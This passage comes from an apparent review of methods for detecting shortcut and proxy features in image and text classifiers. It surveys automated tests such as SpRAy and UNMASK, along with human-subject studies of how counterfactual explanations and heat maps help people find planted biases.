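The 11 per cent for the unbiased classifier shows that some changes are not due to the planted shortcut, and the generator may cause part of them. Xing and colleagues separately used another classifier to check whether effusion status survived a change of view, and it recovered the original status in only 73 per cent of images. Some of these failures may be the second classifier's mistakes. But if the generator sometimes adds or removes fluid, the classifier being audited should change its answer on those images, and an auditor who blames the view is raising a false alarm. A rate of 20 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for an unbiased model.

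This is the same kind of reliance test that an overseer could run on the women's college, but applied to images. Xing and colleagues told the generator which variable to change.

Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), can search for shortcuts that nobody has specified in advance. It produces heat maps for many images and groups similar ones together. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner, the two kinds of heat map should form separate clusters, which a person can then inspect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under conditions they consider realistic for medicine, with little data and a very strong correlation between shortcut and label. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex and when very few images broke the correlation.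 This is a serious weakness, because a model is most likely to learn a shortcut when almost no training images contradict it.

Delzer and Bender mainly compare methods for repairing models. They planted shortcuts in artificial and real image datasets and tested five repair methods. Four of the methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, so the researchers ran each of these twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data. For example, training on an X-ray with the hospital tag removed but the correct diagnosis unchanged teaches the model that the tag does not matter. This method improved performance on new data most consistently.

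That result suggests that visual counterfactuals contain usable evidence about shortcuts, since a model retrained on them relies on the shortcuts less. But this is indirect evidence for detection, and Bender was also lead author on the paper that introduced the method. Someone or something must still supply the correct label for each generated image, which requires knowing whether the change altered the diagnosis.

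### Shortcuts in text

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, and a language model can suggest what to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses both facts in a pipeline that proposes shortcuts and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. Its main dataset, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that contain the word "never" are unusually often contradictions, but a classifier trained on MNLI may or may not use the word.

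The pipeline has four main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, provided that the association holds up in a separate part of the data.
3. A language model rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. A second language model checks the meaning, and the expression from the first step confirms that the pattern has gone.
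4. The classifier processes both versions. If removing the pattern significantly lowers its probability for the associated label, the pipeline concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, without planting any shortcuts. They chose these models because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses, which gave them something close to a known answer. The pipeline selected ten patterns, including word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second. It confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs.

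The last two steps matter because a model may not rely on every pattern in its training data. RoBERTa did not rely on three contradiction patterns that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data. In that data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model relied on this pattern. An overseer who looked only for suspicious correlations in the training data would have raised a false alarm about both models.

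They also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where it should find no proxies. Words such as "awful" correlate strongly with negative reviews, but they express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. The pipeline had enough data to test 13 such patterns across two datasets and confirmed none. This is probably because the editing rule requires the rewritten review to stay negative, so another negative expression replaces the deleted one and the classifier's output barely changes. The check used only one model and one training run.

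The edits are fairly reliable, as 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label in a manual audit. But an edit can change more than the intended pattern, and when several patterns occur in the same text, the pipeline normally removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. They acknowledge that the pipeline cannot find anything that cannot be written as a true-or-false expression, such as a bias towards a topic or a writing style.

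They ran only the first two steps on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers. They found, for instance, that apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with one side of the comparison. Because they had no model to test, this shows only what a reward model trained on such data might learn.

### Proxies that nobody planted

Detecting a proxy in the loan case also requires linking the feature that the model uses to the protected attribute behind it. Cornacchia and colleagues look for this link automatically, using the gender classifier and the counterfactuals described earlier. For each counterfactual, they record how much each feature and the predicted probability of being male changed, then calculate the correlation between the two changes. A feature with a strong correlation is a candidate proxy.

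The researchers tested this on American census data, with models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They removed gender, other sensitive attributes, and every feature with a correlation of 0.35 or more with any of them from one version of the data, then trained a neural network on the remaining features. When the software generated 100 counterfactuals per person, the gender classifier still classified 96 per cent of the women's counterfactuals as male, but only 2 per cent of the men's as female. Two occupations were among the features that correlated strongly with the classifier's predictions. Moving into craft and repair work was associated with a more male prediction, and moving into clerical work with a more female one.

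Those directions are plausible, but they can't be scored against a known answer because nobody planted the proxy. The figures also depend on how the software searches for counterfactuals. For one model trained on the same reduced data, with ten counterfactuals per person, the switching rate for women was 81 per cent when the software invented new profiles and 49 per cent when it picked existing people from the dataset. If the search tends to change occupation and working hours together, both will correlate with predicted gender even if only one of them carries information about gender. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), calls a switch a possible warning sign of discrimination. An auditor could follow it up by changing the occupation alone and running the decision model again.

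### What automated checks leave to people

When an overseer already suspects a feature, a computer can edit it in the input and measure the model's response, which makes reading explanations largely unnecessary. Xing and colleagues' test of the view gives a rate that rises with the bias, whereas the heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. Automated tests also avoid the fatigue that people experience when they review many cases.

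However, these methods mostly depend on people to decide which variable to suspect. Xing and colleagues supplied the variable themselves. Cornacchia and colleagues had to choose gender as the attribute to check and needed data on people's gender to train their classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline comes closest to working alone, but on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, it found patterns that covered only six of the eight demographic groups marked in the data. It missed "male" and "female", so an auditor who relied on it to check for gender bias would have received no warning.

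The same dataset shows that a confirmed pattern is not necessarily a proxy. The pipeline found ten patterns there and, by removing them jointly, confirmed that both classifiers relied on them. One of the ten was derogatory language, which most people would consider an excellent reason to call a comment toxic. The pipeline can establish that a model uses a feature, but a person has to go through the list and judge whether each use is legitimate. That depends on the model's purpose, as it did with the default rates in the Earnest case.

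Reading a plain-language list of tested features may well be easier than interpreting a heat map. For images, *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) combines visual comparisons with automatic flagging of similar cases, which could reduce how much a person has to look at. None of these measurements can show whether people would draw the right conclusion from what they see. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier extracted a clear signal from explanations, but when Adebayo and colleagues showed explanations to 200 people, those who had not heard about the planted signal did not reliably reject the faulty models.

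## What people learn from counterfactual explanations

Someone who reads a counterfactual about one case has to infer how the model treats other cases. Researchers can test this with forward prediction, giving people new inputs and asking what the model will output. For example, an overseer who has learned that the loan model penalises women's colleges should expect it to refuse their graduates more often. Many studies instead ask people how well they understand a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations, and the answers often don't match how well people predict its outputs.

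### Predicting a drink-driving app

In an experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict the verdicts of a simulated app that judges whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the stomach is full. The researchers picked cases where changing a single feature would reverse the verdict, and built each explanation around that feature.

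In the first phase, participants predicted the verdict in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. The counterfactual group also learned, for example, that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. The causal group learned that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. These are the results, with accuracy averaged over both phases and ratings added up over several questions:

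| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but the causal group did not differ reliably from either. The counterfactual group's lead over the control group was small, at 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers in 40. Always giving the same verdict would have scored 50 per cent. The lead also did not grow reliably between the phases, though it might have if the explanations had gradually improved people's understanding of the app.

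People who saw counterfactuals were much more satisfied with their explanations and trusted the app more than people who saw causal explanations, although the two groups predicted about equally well. A developer who chose between the formats based on users' ratings would conclude that counterfactuals had taught users far more. The control group, which saw no explanations, was not significantly less satisfied than the counterfactual group.

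Participants predicted more accurately when asked about gender or stomach fullness, which have two values each, than when asked about weight or drinking time. Their accuracy improved from the first phase to the second only for the two-valued features. This happened whatever explanation people received, so it probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values matters, as drinking time took 60 values in their materials. If so, people may find it easier to learn how a model treats a hospital tag or a women's college than the default rate at an applicant's college.

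The experiment favored counterfactuals by including the same number of explanations for each feature, whereas a search for the nearest counterfactual might never return the college. It also contained no proxy, since alcohol affects men and women differently and the app had good reason to use gender.

Predicting a model's output is a demanding test for an overseer, who may only need to know that the college affects the output and roughly how much. Warren and colleagues review an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin adviser, in which contrastive rules helped people identify the feature behind a piece of advice. These people also felt they understood the system better. But they predicted its advice no better than a control group and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

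*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, could replace human participants in such studies. The researchers gave 14 models adapted versions of five human experiments and compared the models' rankings of explanations with people's. One of the human rankings was the drink-driving order of counterfactual, then causal, then control. The app's formula was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers used anonymous features with random relationships instead. They report that the models' rankings generally tended towards the human ones across the five experiments, most strongly for models from OpenAI and Qwen. This adds little support for the drink-driving order, because its neighbouring groups are only about two points apart, and Kenny and colleagues warn that rankings are fragile when the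 human averages are close.

### Feeding aliens

People who already know something about alcohol may predict the app's verdicts without learning anything from the explanations. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) avoided this by using an invented subject. Players look after a pack of aliens and choose how many leaves, up to six, to feed them from each of five plants. A trained model calculates from this choice how much the pack grows or shrinks. The game has 12 rounds, and after every second round players see a summary of their last two choices. One group also sees counterfactuals, which are alternative choices that would have led to better growth.

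In the first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment, with 43 other players, dropped the plant 5 requirement.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group of players saw the counterfactual closest to their choice, while the other saw only "plausible" ones taken from the model's training data. In this version, plant 2 helped if the player met either of the two conditions. The analysis covered 74 players.

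After each game, the researchers asked which plants had mattered. Someone guessing at random would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average.

| Plants that mattered | What players saw | Pack size | Plants classified correctly | Felt helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, both conditions needed | Counterfactuals | Grew | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| | Summary only | Stuck at the minimum | 1.9 | 1.8 |
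| Two | Counterfactuals | Larger from round 5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| | Summary only | Grew more slowly | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Three, either condition enough | Closest counterfactuals | Larger in the last two rounds | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| | Plausible counterfactuals | Smaller | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Counterfactuals clearly helped people play better. In the hardest version, nobody without them got the pack above its minimum size of two. But in the two-plant version, better play did not come with better knowledge of the relevant plants. The counterfactual group had much larger packs than the control group and rated its feedback as more helpful, yet the two groups classified about the same number of plants correctly.

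Kuhl and colleagues point out that, despite this average, every player who saw counterfactuals knew that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57 per cent of the others. On the remaining four plants, the counterfactual group therefore got about 2.2 right and the control group about 2.4, when guessing would give 2. The counterfactuals had apparently taught players the most important feature and almost nothing about the rest, including the condition on plant 4.

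In the third experiment, players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than those who saw plausible ones, although the researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to teach players more. Only the plausible group identified the relevant plants better than chance, but the difference between the two groups was not significant, so the result doesn't establish that plausible counterfactuals give people a better picture of the model.

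A likely reason for the gap is that players can enter a counterfactual's suggested leaves in the next round and watch the pack grow without working out which of the changes mattered. Kuhl and colleagues similarly suggest that a rough early idea of the right diet may be enough for good choices but too vague for players to say which plants count. A loan applicant might be content with a set of changes that works, but an overseer needs to know which feature the model responds to.

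### Ranges instead of single points

If people generalise badly from single counterfactuals, ranges might help. An interval counterfactual for the loan applicant could say that the model would have accepted her with any income between $65,000 and $80,000. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this format with 236 people and a model that predicts house prices from ten features. They divided participants into four groups, which received no explanation, feature attributions, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Everyone then did three tasks:

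1. **Estimating the true price with help.** Participants saw the house's features, the model's prediction and their group's type of explanation. The interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The other two groups did not.
2. **Predicting the model.** Participants saw only the features and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
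3. **Choosing whom to trust.** Participants decided whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues take the first result as evidence that intervals improve understanding of the model. A simpler explanation is that the intervals may have persuaded participants to stay closer to the model's prediction, which they could see while making their own estimates. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so staying closer to the prediction would have improved their scores whether or not they understood the model. The second task was forward prediction, and none of the explanations improved performance on it.

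The interval group thus relied on the model more, even though it could predict the model's output no better than other participants could. This is harmless, and may even be useful, when the model is accurate. If the model relied on a proxy, the same explanations could make overseers more willing to accept its outputs without helping them anticipate its errors. The experiment did not include such a model, so this is a conjecture.

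### The counterfactuals that people make and choose

People also have their own ideas about what a counterfactual should look like. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. For each image, the students learned the network's label and the correct one, for instance that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3. They used a simple drawing tool to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. Four algorithms, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, produced counterfactuals for the same images.

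The students made much larger changes than three of the four algorithms. The researchers had told half the students to make the smallest changes possible, and these students changed less than the others but still more than those three algorithms. The fourth algorithm also made large changes, but the network seldom gave the resulting digits a high confidence score. The network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the students' images, 0.62 for those made with Wachter and colleagues' method and 0.33 for those of the fourth algorithm. The students' figure comes from an average of all their drawings of each digit, which gave the researchers one human image to compare with each machine image, so it may not describe any individual's drawing.

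A pilot with five people and 30 quick sketches of objects shows the difference more vividly. The network had mistaken a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms made nearly invisible changes to a few pixels.

An overseer looking for proxies would be mistaken to treat the human images as a ground truth that algorithms ought to imitate, as Delaney and colleagues do. The participants knew the right answer but had no information about how the network reached the wrong one, so they drew the features that identify a helicopter. Suppose the network had actually relied on a smudge in the corner of the page. Nobody would have thought of erasing it, and software trained to imitate people would add rotor blades too. The new image might well change the network's answer, but the overseer would learn nothing about the smudge from it.

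People's preferences between ready-made counterfactuals pose a similar problem. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people a series of refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which counterfactual they found more acceptable. Participants preferred the one closer to the original application, by the usual distance measure, in 63.81 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

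This figure applies only to pairs the researchers selected because the usual measure favoured one option and a second measure, weighted by their own estimate of how hard each feature is to change, favoured the other. Participants often disagreed with those weights. One would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than asked for a smaller loan. In a second study, with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues learned separate weights for each person and added limits on how much change that person would accept. The resulting model predicted people's choices with 84 per cent accuracy.

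Software that follows applicants' preferences can hide faults from an overseer, just as a filter for changeable features does. The researchers discarded counterfactuals that seemed implausible or counterintuitive, such as any in which the applicant's income fell. If a faulty model penalised high incomes, those counterfactuals would be the ones to reveal it.

Even when the software returns the proxy, readers may not know how to interpret it. Someone who asks why a model diagnosed arthritis probably expects the counterfactual to show a healthier joint. If it shows the same knee without the hospital tag, she could conclude that the model uses the tag, that the explanation software is broken, or that the tag happened to change along with something that matters. The experiments with aliens avoided this difficulty because participants had no firm beliefs about what aliens eat, and the drink-driving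 app used only features that people would expect. None of these experiments measured how people interpret a true explanation that looks irrelevant.

### Taking the model for the world

An odd feature can also mislead people in the opposite way, if they believe the explanation and think they have learned something about the world from it. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested this with 93 people, who had to advise a friend on how to raise his salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, and a few seem unrelated, such as owning an office plant.

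One group answered questions about these factors without hearing about any AI. A second group learned that an AI system used them and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then gave two ratings from 0 to 100. The first measured belief in a correlation, through how far they expected people with the plant to earn more. The second measured belief in a cause, through how strongly they would recommend that Tom get a plant to try to raise his salary.

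People who read counterfactuals recommended the changes significantly more strongly than either of the other groups, but their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of the group that had seen only the prediction. So the counterfactuals had made people readier to treat the factors as causes, rather than just convincing them that the factors were good predictors. The groups did not differ significantly on an advanced degree or the choice between public and private sector, perhaps because people already believed that these affect pay.

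The effect was fairly small, and a recommendation is an imperfect measure of belief. Some participants may have thought they were supposed to follow the system's hints, since every counterfactual pointed towards a higher salary. But the finding held up in a second experiment with 271 people.

In that experiment, half of the participants also read a warning that a factor's correlation with salary does not mean it causes a higher salary. Those in the groups that had heard about the AI system also read that such systems learn correlations, and those given counterfactuals read that the explanations were about correlations too. The warning lowered the counterfactual group's recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. The researchers repeated the warning before the questions, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of a single warning would last.

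The confusion matters for oversight because a reader who mistakes a proxy for a real cause has no reason to object to it. Suppose the loan officer reads that the model would have accepted the applicant if she had attended a co-educational college. The statement is true and names the right feature, and the officer notices it. If the officer concludes that co-educational colleges turn out more reliable borrowers, the model will seem to her to reflect a useful fact about lending. The explanation has then helped her through the first two of the four steps to detection but made the third harder.

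Tešić and Hahn's note might keep her from drawing that conclusion, but she would not learn from it that the college is a proxy. The note lowered recommendations for almost all the factors, both sensible and absurd. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than a gain in sensitivity, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

The distinction between cause and correlation also doesn't match the one between legitimate features and proxies. The shadow that fluid casts on a chest X-ray does not cause the fluid, but a diagnostic model should use it. An overseer who rejected every feature merely correlated with the diagnosis would reject the shadow along with the hospital tag. To tell them apart, she has to know that fluid produces the shadow wherever the patient is treated, while the tag shows only which hospital took the X-ray.

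## Experiments in which people look for biases in image classifiers

In the experiments where people fed aliens or predicted drink-driving verdicts, the models had no fault to find. Other researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers to rely on something they shouldn't, then tested whether people notice.

### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

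Ribeiro et al. (2016) trained a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with feature attributions and answered the same questions.

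| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This was an easy test, though Adebayo and colleagues count it among the demonstrations that made explanations look like an effective way to find shortcuts. Twelve students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, and both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow. Snow also takes up much of the picture, is easy to name, and clearly isn't part of a wolf. A small tag in the corner of an X-ray is much easier to overlook, and a reader who sees it may not know what it is.

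The design also leaves some doubt about how much the explanations helped. Every student answered first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same ten photographs a second time. The experiment didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would have made students distrust a sound classifier too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

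A larger follow-up, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), removed some of these doubts. It used the same type of neural network and a similar set of photographs, and divided 242 people into eight groups. Six groups each saw a different kind of feature attribution, one saw no explanations, and one saw sham heat maps, which marked the visually striking parts of a picture and had nothing to do with the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five of the model's predictions, then predicted its answers on seven new photographs without any explanations. The model misclassified about half of the photographs, so somebody who always named the correct animal would have scored about 50 per cent.

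Three of the six attribution methods improved people's predictions significantly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for those three methods and the two comparison groups. It also includes results from a second experiment, in which 241 other people tried to predict how a standard network would classify kit foxes and red foxes.

| What people saw while learning | Wolves and huskies | Kit foxes and red foxes |
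|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 58.8% |
| Sham heat maps | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 61.4% |

So feature attributions can help people learn that a model relies on snow. The sham heat maps did not help, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at. But none of the six methods made a significant difference with the foxes.

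Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the heat map marks the background in photos of a wolf and a husky, the reader can see snow in one and grass in the other. But if it marks the ears of two foxes, the reader sees similar ears and can't tell whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. They measured how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes and found that the methods were less useful when the regions were more similar. The usual automated scores for faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

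This would also help explain why heat maps failed to reveal the blurred backgrounds in the tests described earlier. Counterfactual images might do better.

### Peeky and Stretchy

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual images on people who were looking for biases. They also asked whether explanations are any better than looking at a model's outputs. They gave the example of Twitter's picture-cropping tool, whose users discovered without any explanation software that it favoured white people over people of colour.

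The researchers invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that nobody would have prior beliefs about them. Each consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in the same extended position. The other pair is closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky than on a Stretchy. In a narrow range of positions between the two, the legs don't show which animal it is.

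They then planted two biases in the training images:

- **Block shape.** Clear Peekies consisted mostly of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks. Among the ambiguous animals, shape was random, so it added nothing to what the model could learn from the legs.
- **Colour.** Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The pattern faded out among the clear ones. Colour therefore helped the model exactly where the legs were no use, but it was harder to spot in the images as a whole.

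Background colour and body posture had no connection with the type of animal.

To find out what the trained model relied on, they changed one attribute of an image at a time and recorded how the output changed. They measured how often the model's prediction switched to the other animal. They also calculated *R*², the share of the variation in the output's change that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. It is close to 1 if shifting the attribute in one direction consistently shifts the output in one direction, and close to 0 if the output changes at random.

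| Attribute changed | Model switched animal | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Bending the body flipped the model's answer almost as often as changing the block shape did. Only the direction of the effect distinguishes the two changes. A model relies on a feature only if changing that feature moves the output in a systematic direction, so an overseer who changes the background of one image and sees the answer flip has not yet shown that the model relies on the background.

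### Fifty pictures, three ways of choosing them

Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays, each a grid of 50 pictures.

The **baseline** display showed ordinary images with no explanation. It sorted them into five columns by the model's output, from very certain that the animal was a Peeky, through unsure, to very certain that it was a Stretchy.

The **counterfactual** display had the same columns, but each row showed a single animal, redrawn to get a different output in each column. The model made this possible because it was an invertible neural network. It converts an image *x* into a list of numbers *z* = φ(*x*) and calculates its score as

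*f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*

where *w* and *b* are fixed after training. To raise the score, the software adds a multiple of *w* to *z* and runs the network backwards:

*x̃* = φ⁻¹(*z* + α*w*)

The score rises by exactly α*w*ᵀ*w*. The classifier itself produces the picture here, whereas the chest X-ray counterfactuals described earlier came from a separate generator, which could add changes of its own.

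The concept display showed concepts that a program had found inside the network. Each row had five example images for one concept, with the matching region highlighted.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model, with a bonus of £0.40 for every correct answer, and gave reasons in writing. The researchers removed 48 people whose written answers were copied and pasted or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. This is the percentage who judged each attribute correctly:

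| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| **All five** | | **80.8** | **84.5** | **32.2** |

Overall, the counterfactual group did not do significantly better than people who had just looked at sorted pictures (P = 0.441). The researchers had registered a prediction that it would before collecting any data.

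Far more people discovered the colour bias, which was the hardest to see, when they had counterfactuals. In a preliminary study of the baseline display, only 49 per cent of 43 participants had found it. In a still earlier test with 30 people, *Two4Two* (2021), 43 per cent found a planted colour bias and 47 per cent a planted rotation bias in a simple display of examples. So roughly half of people miss a bias of this kind when they see only the outputs, and counterfactuals reduced that to fewer than one in five. However, Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered the comparisons for single attributes, and the result for colour was only moderately strong (P = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests).

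Averaged over the three relevant attributes, the counterfactual group recognised 91 per cent and the baseline group 79 per cent. The counterfactual group also raised more false alarms about the background, at 25 per cent on the two irrelevant attributes compared with 17 per cent for the baseline group. An auditor might accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed features, since a quick test can clear a wrongly suspected feature but a feature that no one notices won't be tested.

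Removing participants may have made the counterfactuals look more helpful than they were. Of the 80 people who completed the study in each group, the researchers removed 18 from the counterfactual group, 21 from the concept group and 9 from the baseline group. If some of those removed had misunderstood the explanations rather than the task, counterfactual and concept explanations are harder to use than the table suggests.

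### Why people got it wrong

The false alarms about the background came from the counterfactual images themselves, which were misleading. A general readiness to call things relevant doesn't explain them, because the two groups did equally well on posture. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure each attribute in the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.66 on average along a row, block shape by 0.62 and animal colour by 0.44. The background changed by only 0.045, but some people could see the change.

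Twenty-nine participants wrote that the background stayed the same, and so judged it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed that it changed. Twelve of them concluded that the model used the background, and nine decided that the change was too slight to matter. The nine were right about this model, but ignoring slight changes would be dangerous in general, because a model can easily respond to them. A larger change doesn't reliably indicate a more important feature either, since block shape changed more than colour in these pictures but the model relied more on colour.

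The pictures with altered backgrounds were true counterfactuals, since the model did give them the scores shown, but they changed more than was necessary. When several things change at once, a reader can't tell which one produced the new score, even with an exact image generator. She would need a picture in which only the background differs.

Across all three displays, many participants also wrongly expected a relevant attribute to separate the two animals perfectly. One dismissed colour because some Peekies and some Stretchies were blue. Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias. Others looked for tendencies and wrote, for example, that a Peeky was more likely to be blue, although there were exceptions.

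The same mistake would make people miss most real proxies. The loan model from earlier accepts some graduates of women's colleges because their incomes are high enough. A loan officer who thinks a relevant feature must always decide the outcome would stop suspecting the college as soon as she saw one of its graduates accepted. A tutorial could probably correct this mistake, and would help with any kind of explanation.

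The concept group scored 32.2 per cent overall, which is worse than random guessing. (This figure comes from the table in the paper; the text gives 31.7.) About 81 per cent of the group called the background relevant, but only 46 per cent called the legs relevant. Many had expected the display to highlight all of a relevant feature in every image. Instead, one complained, "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Since an animal's colour, shape and legs are all in the same place, highlighting the whole animal can't show which of them matters. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the model's output. This method might do much better on a hospital tag, which occupies a separate part of the image.

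Even the counterfactual group had help that a real overseer would lack, because the questions named the five attributes. Participants had to decide whether colour mattered, but they didn't have to think of colour themselves or decide whether the model should use it. The study therefore covers only the first two of the four steps to detection, and participants got a strong hint at the second.

### Warned and unwarned users

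Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted signal. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 30 were machine-learning researchers.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps; some saw scores from TCAV, which tests concepts that a user defines; and some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

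| What people saw | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant, but point out that none of the groups clearly rejected the faulty models. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, which suggests that explanations made the typical participant unsure about a model they would otherwise probably have recommended. A hospital might respond to that doubt with further checks, or it might use the model anyway.

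People who saw influential training images also gave sound models a 3, so their hesitation about the faulty ones was apparently just increased caution. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated sound models one point higher than faulty ones, which is some evidence that they noticed the fault without a warning. This result is slightly more favourable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that the methods are ineffective.

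However, a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence. In the control group, people who had received the warning rated the faulty models one point higher than the sound ones, although they saw no explanations that could have misled them. A one-point difference in the right direction could therefore also arise without explanations.

Only the warned participants with TCAV scores rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. This is probably because TCAV scores each concept separately, so a person who has heard that tags may be a problem can look up the score for tags. With the other methods, she has to pick an image that contains the tag and then judge whether a bright patch on it is bright enough, or whether there are suspiciously many tags among the training images that the software returns. Heat maps can also highlight a tag that the model ignores, as the tests without human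 judges showed.

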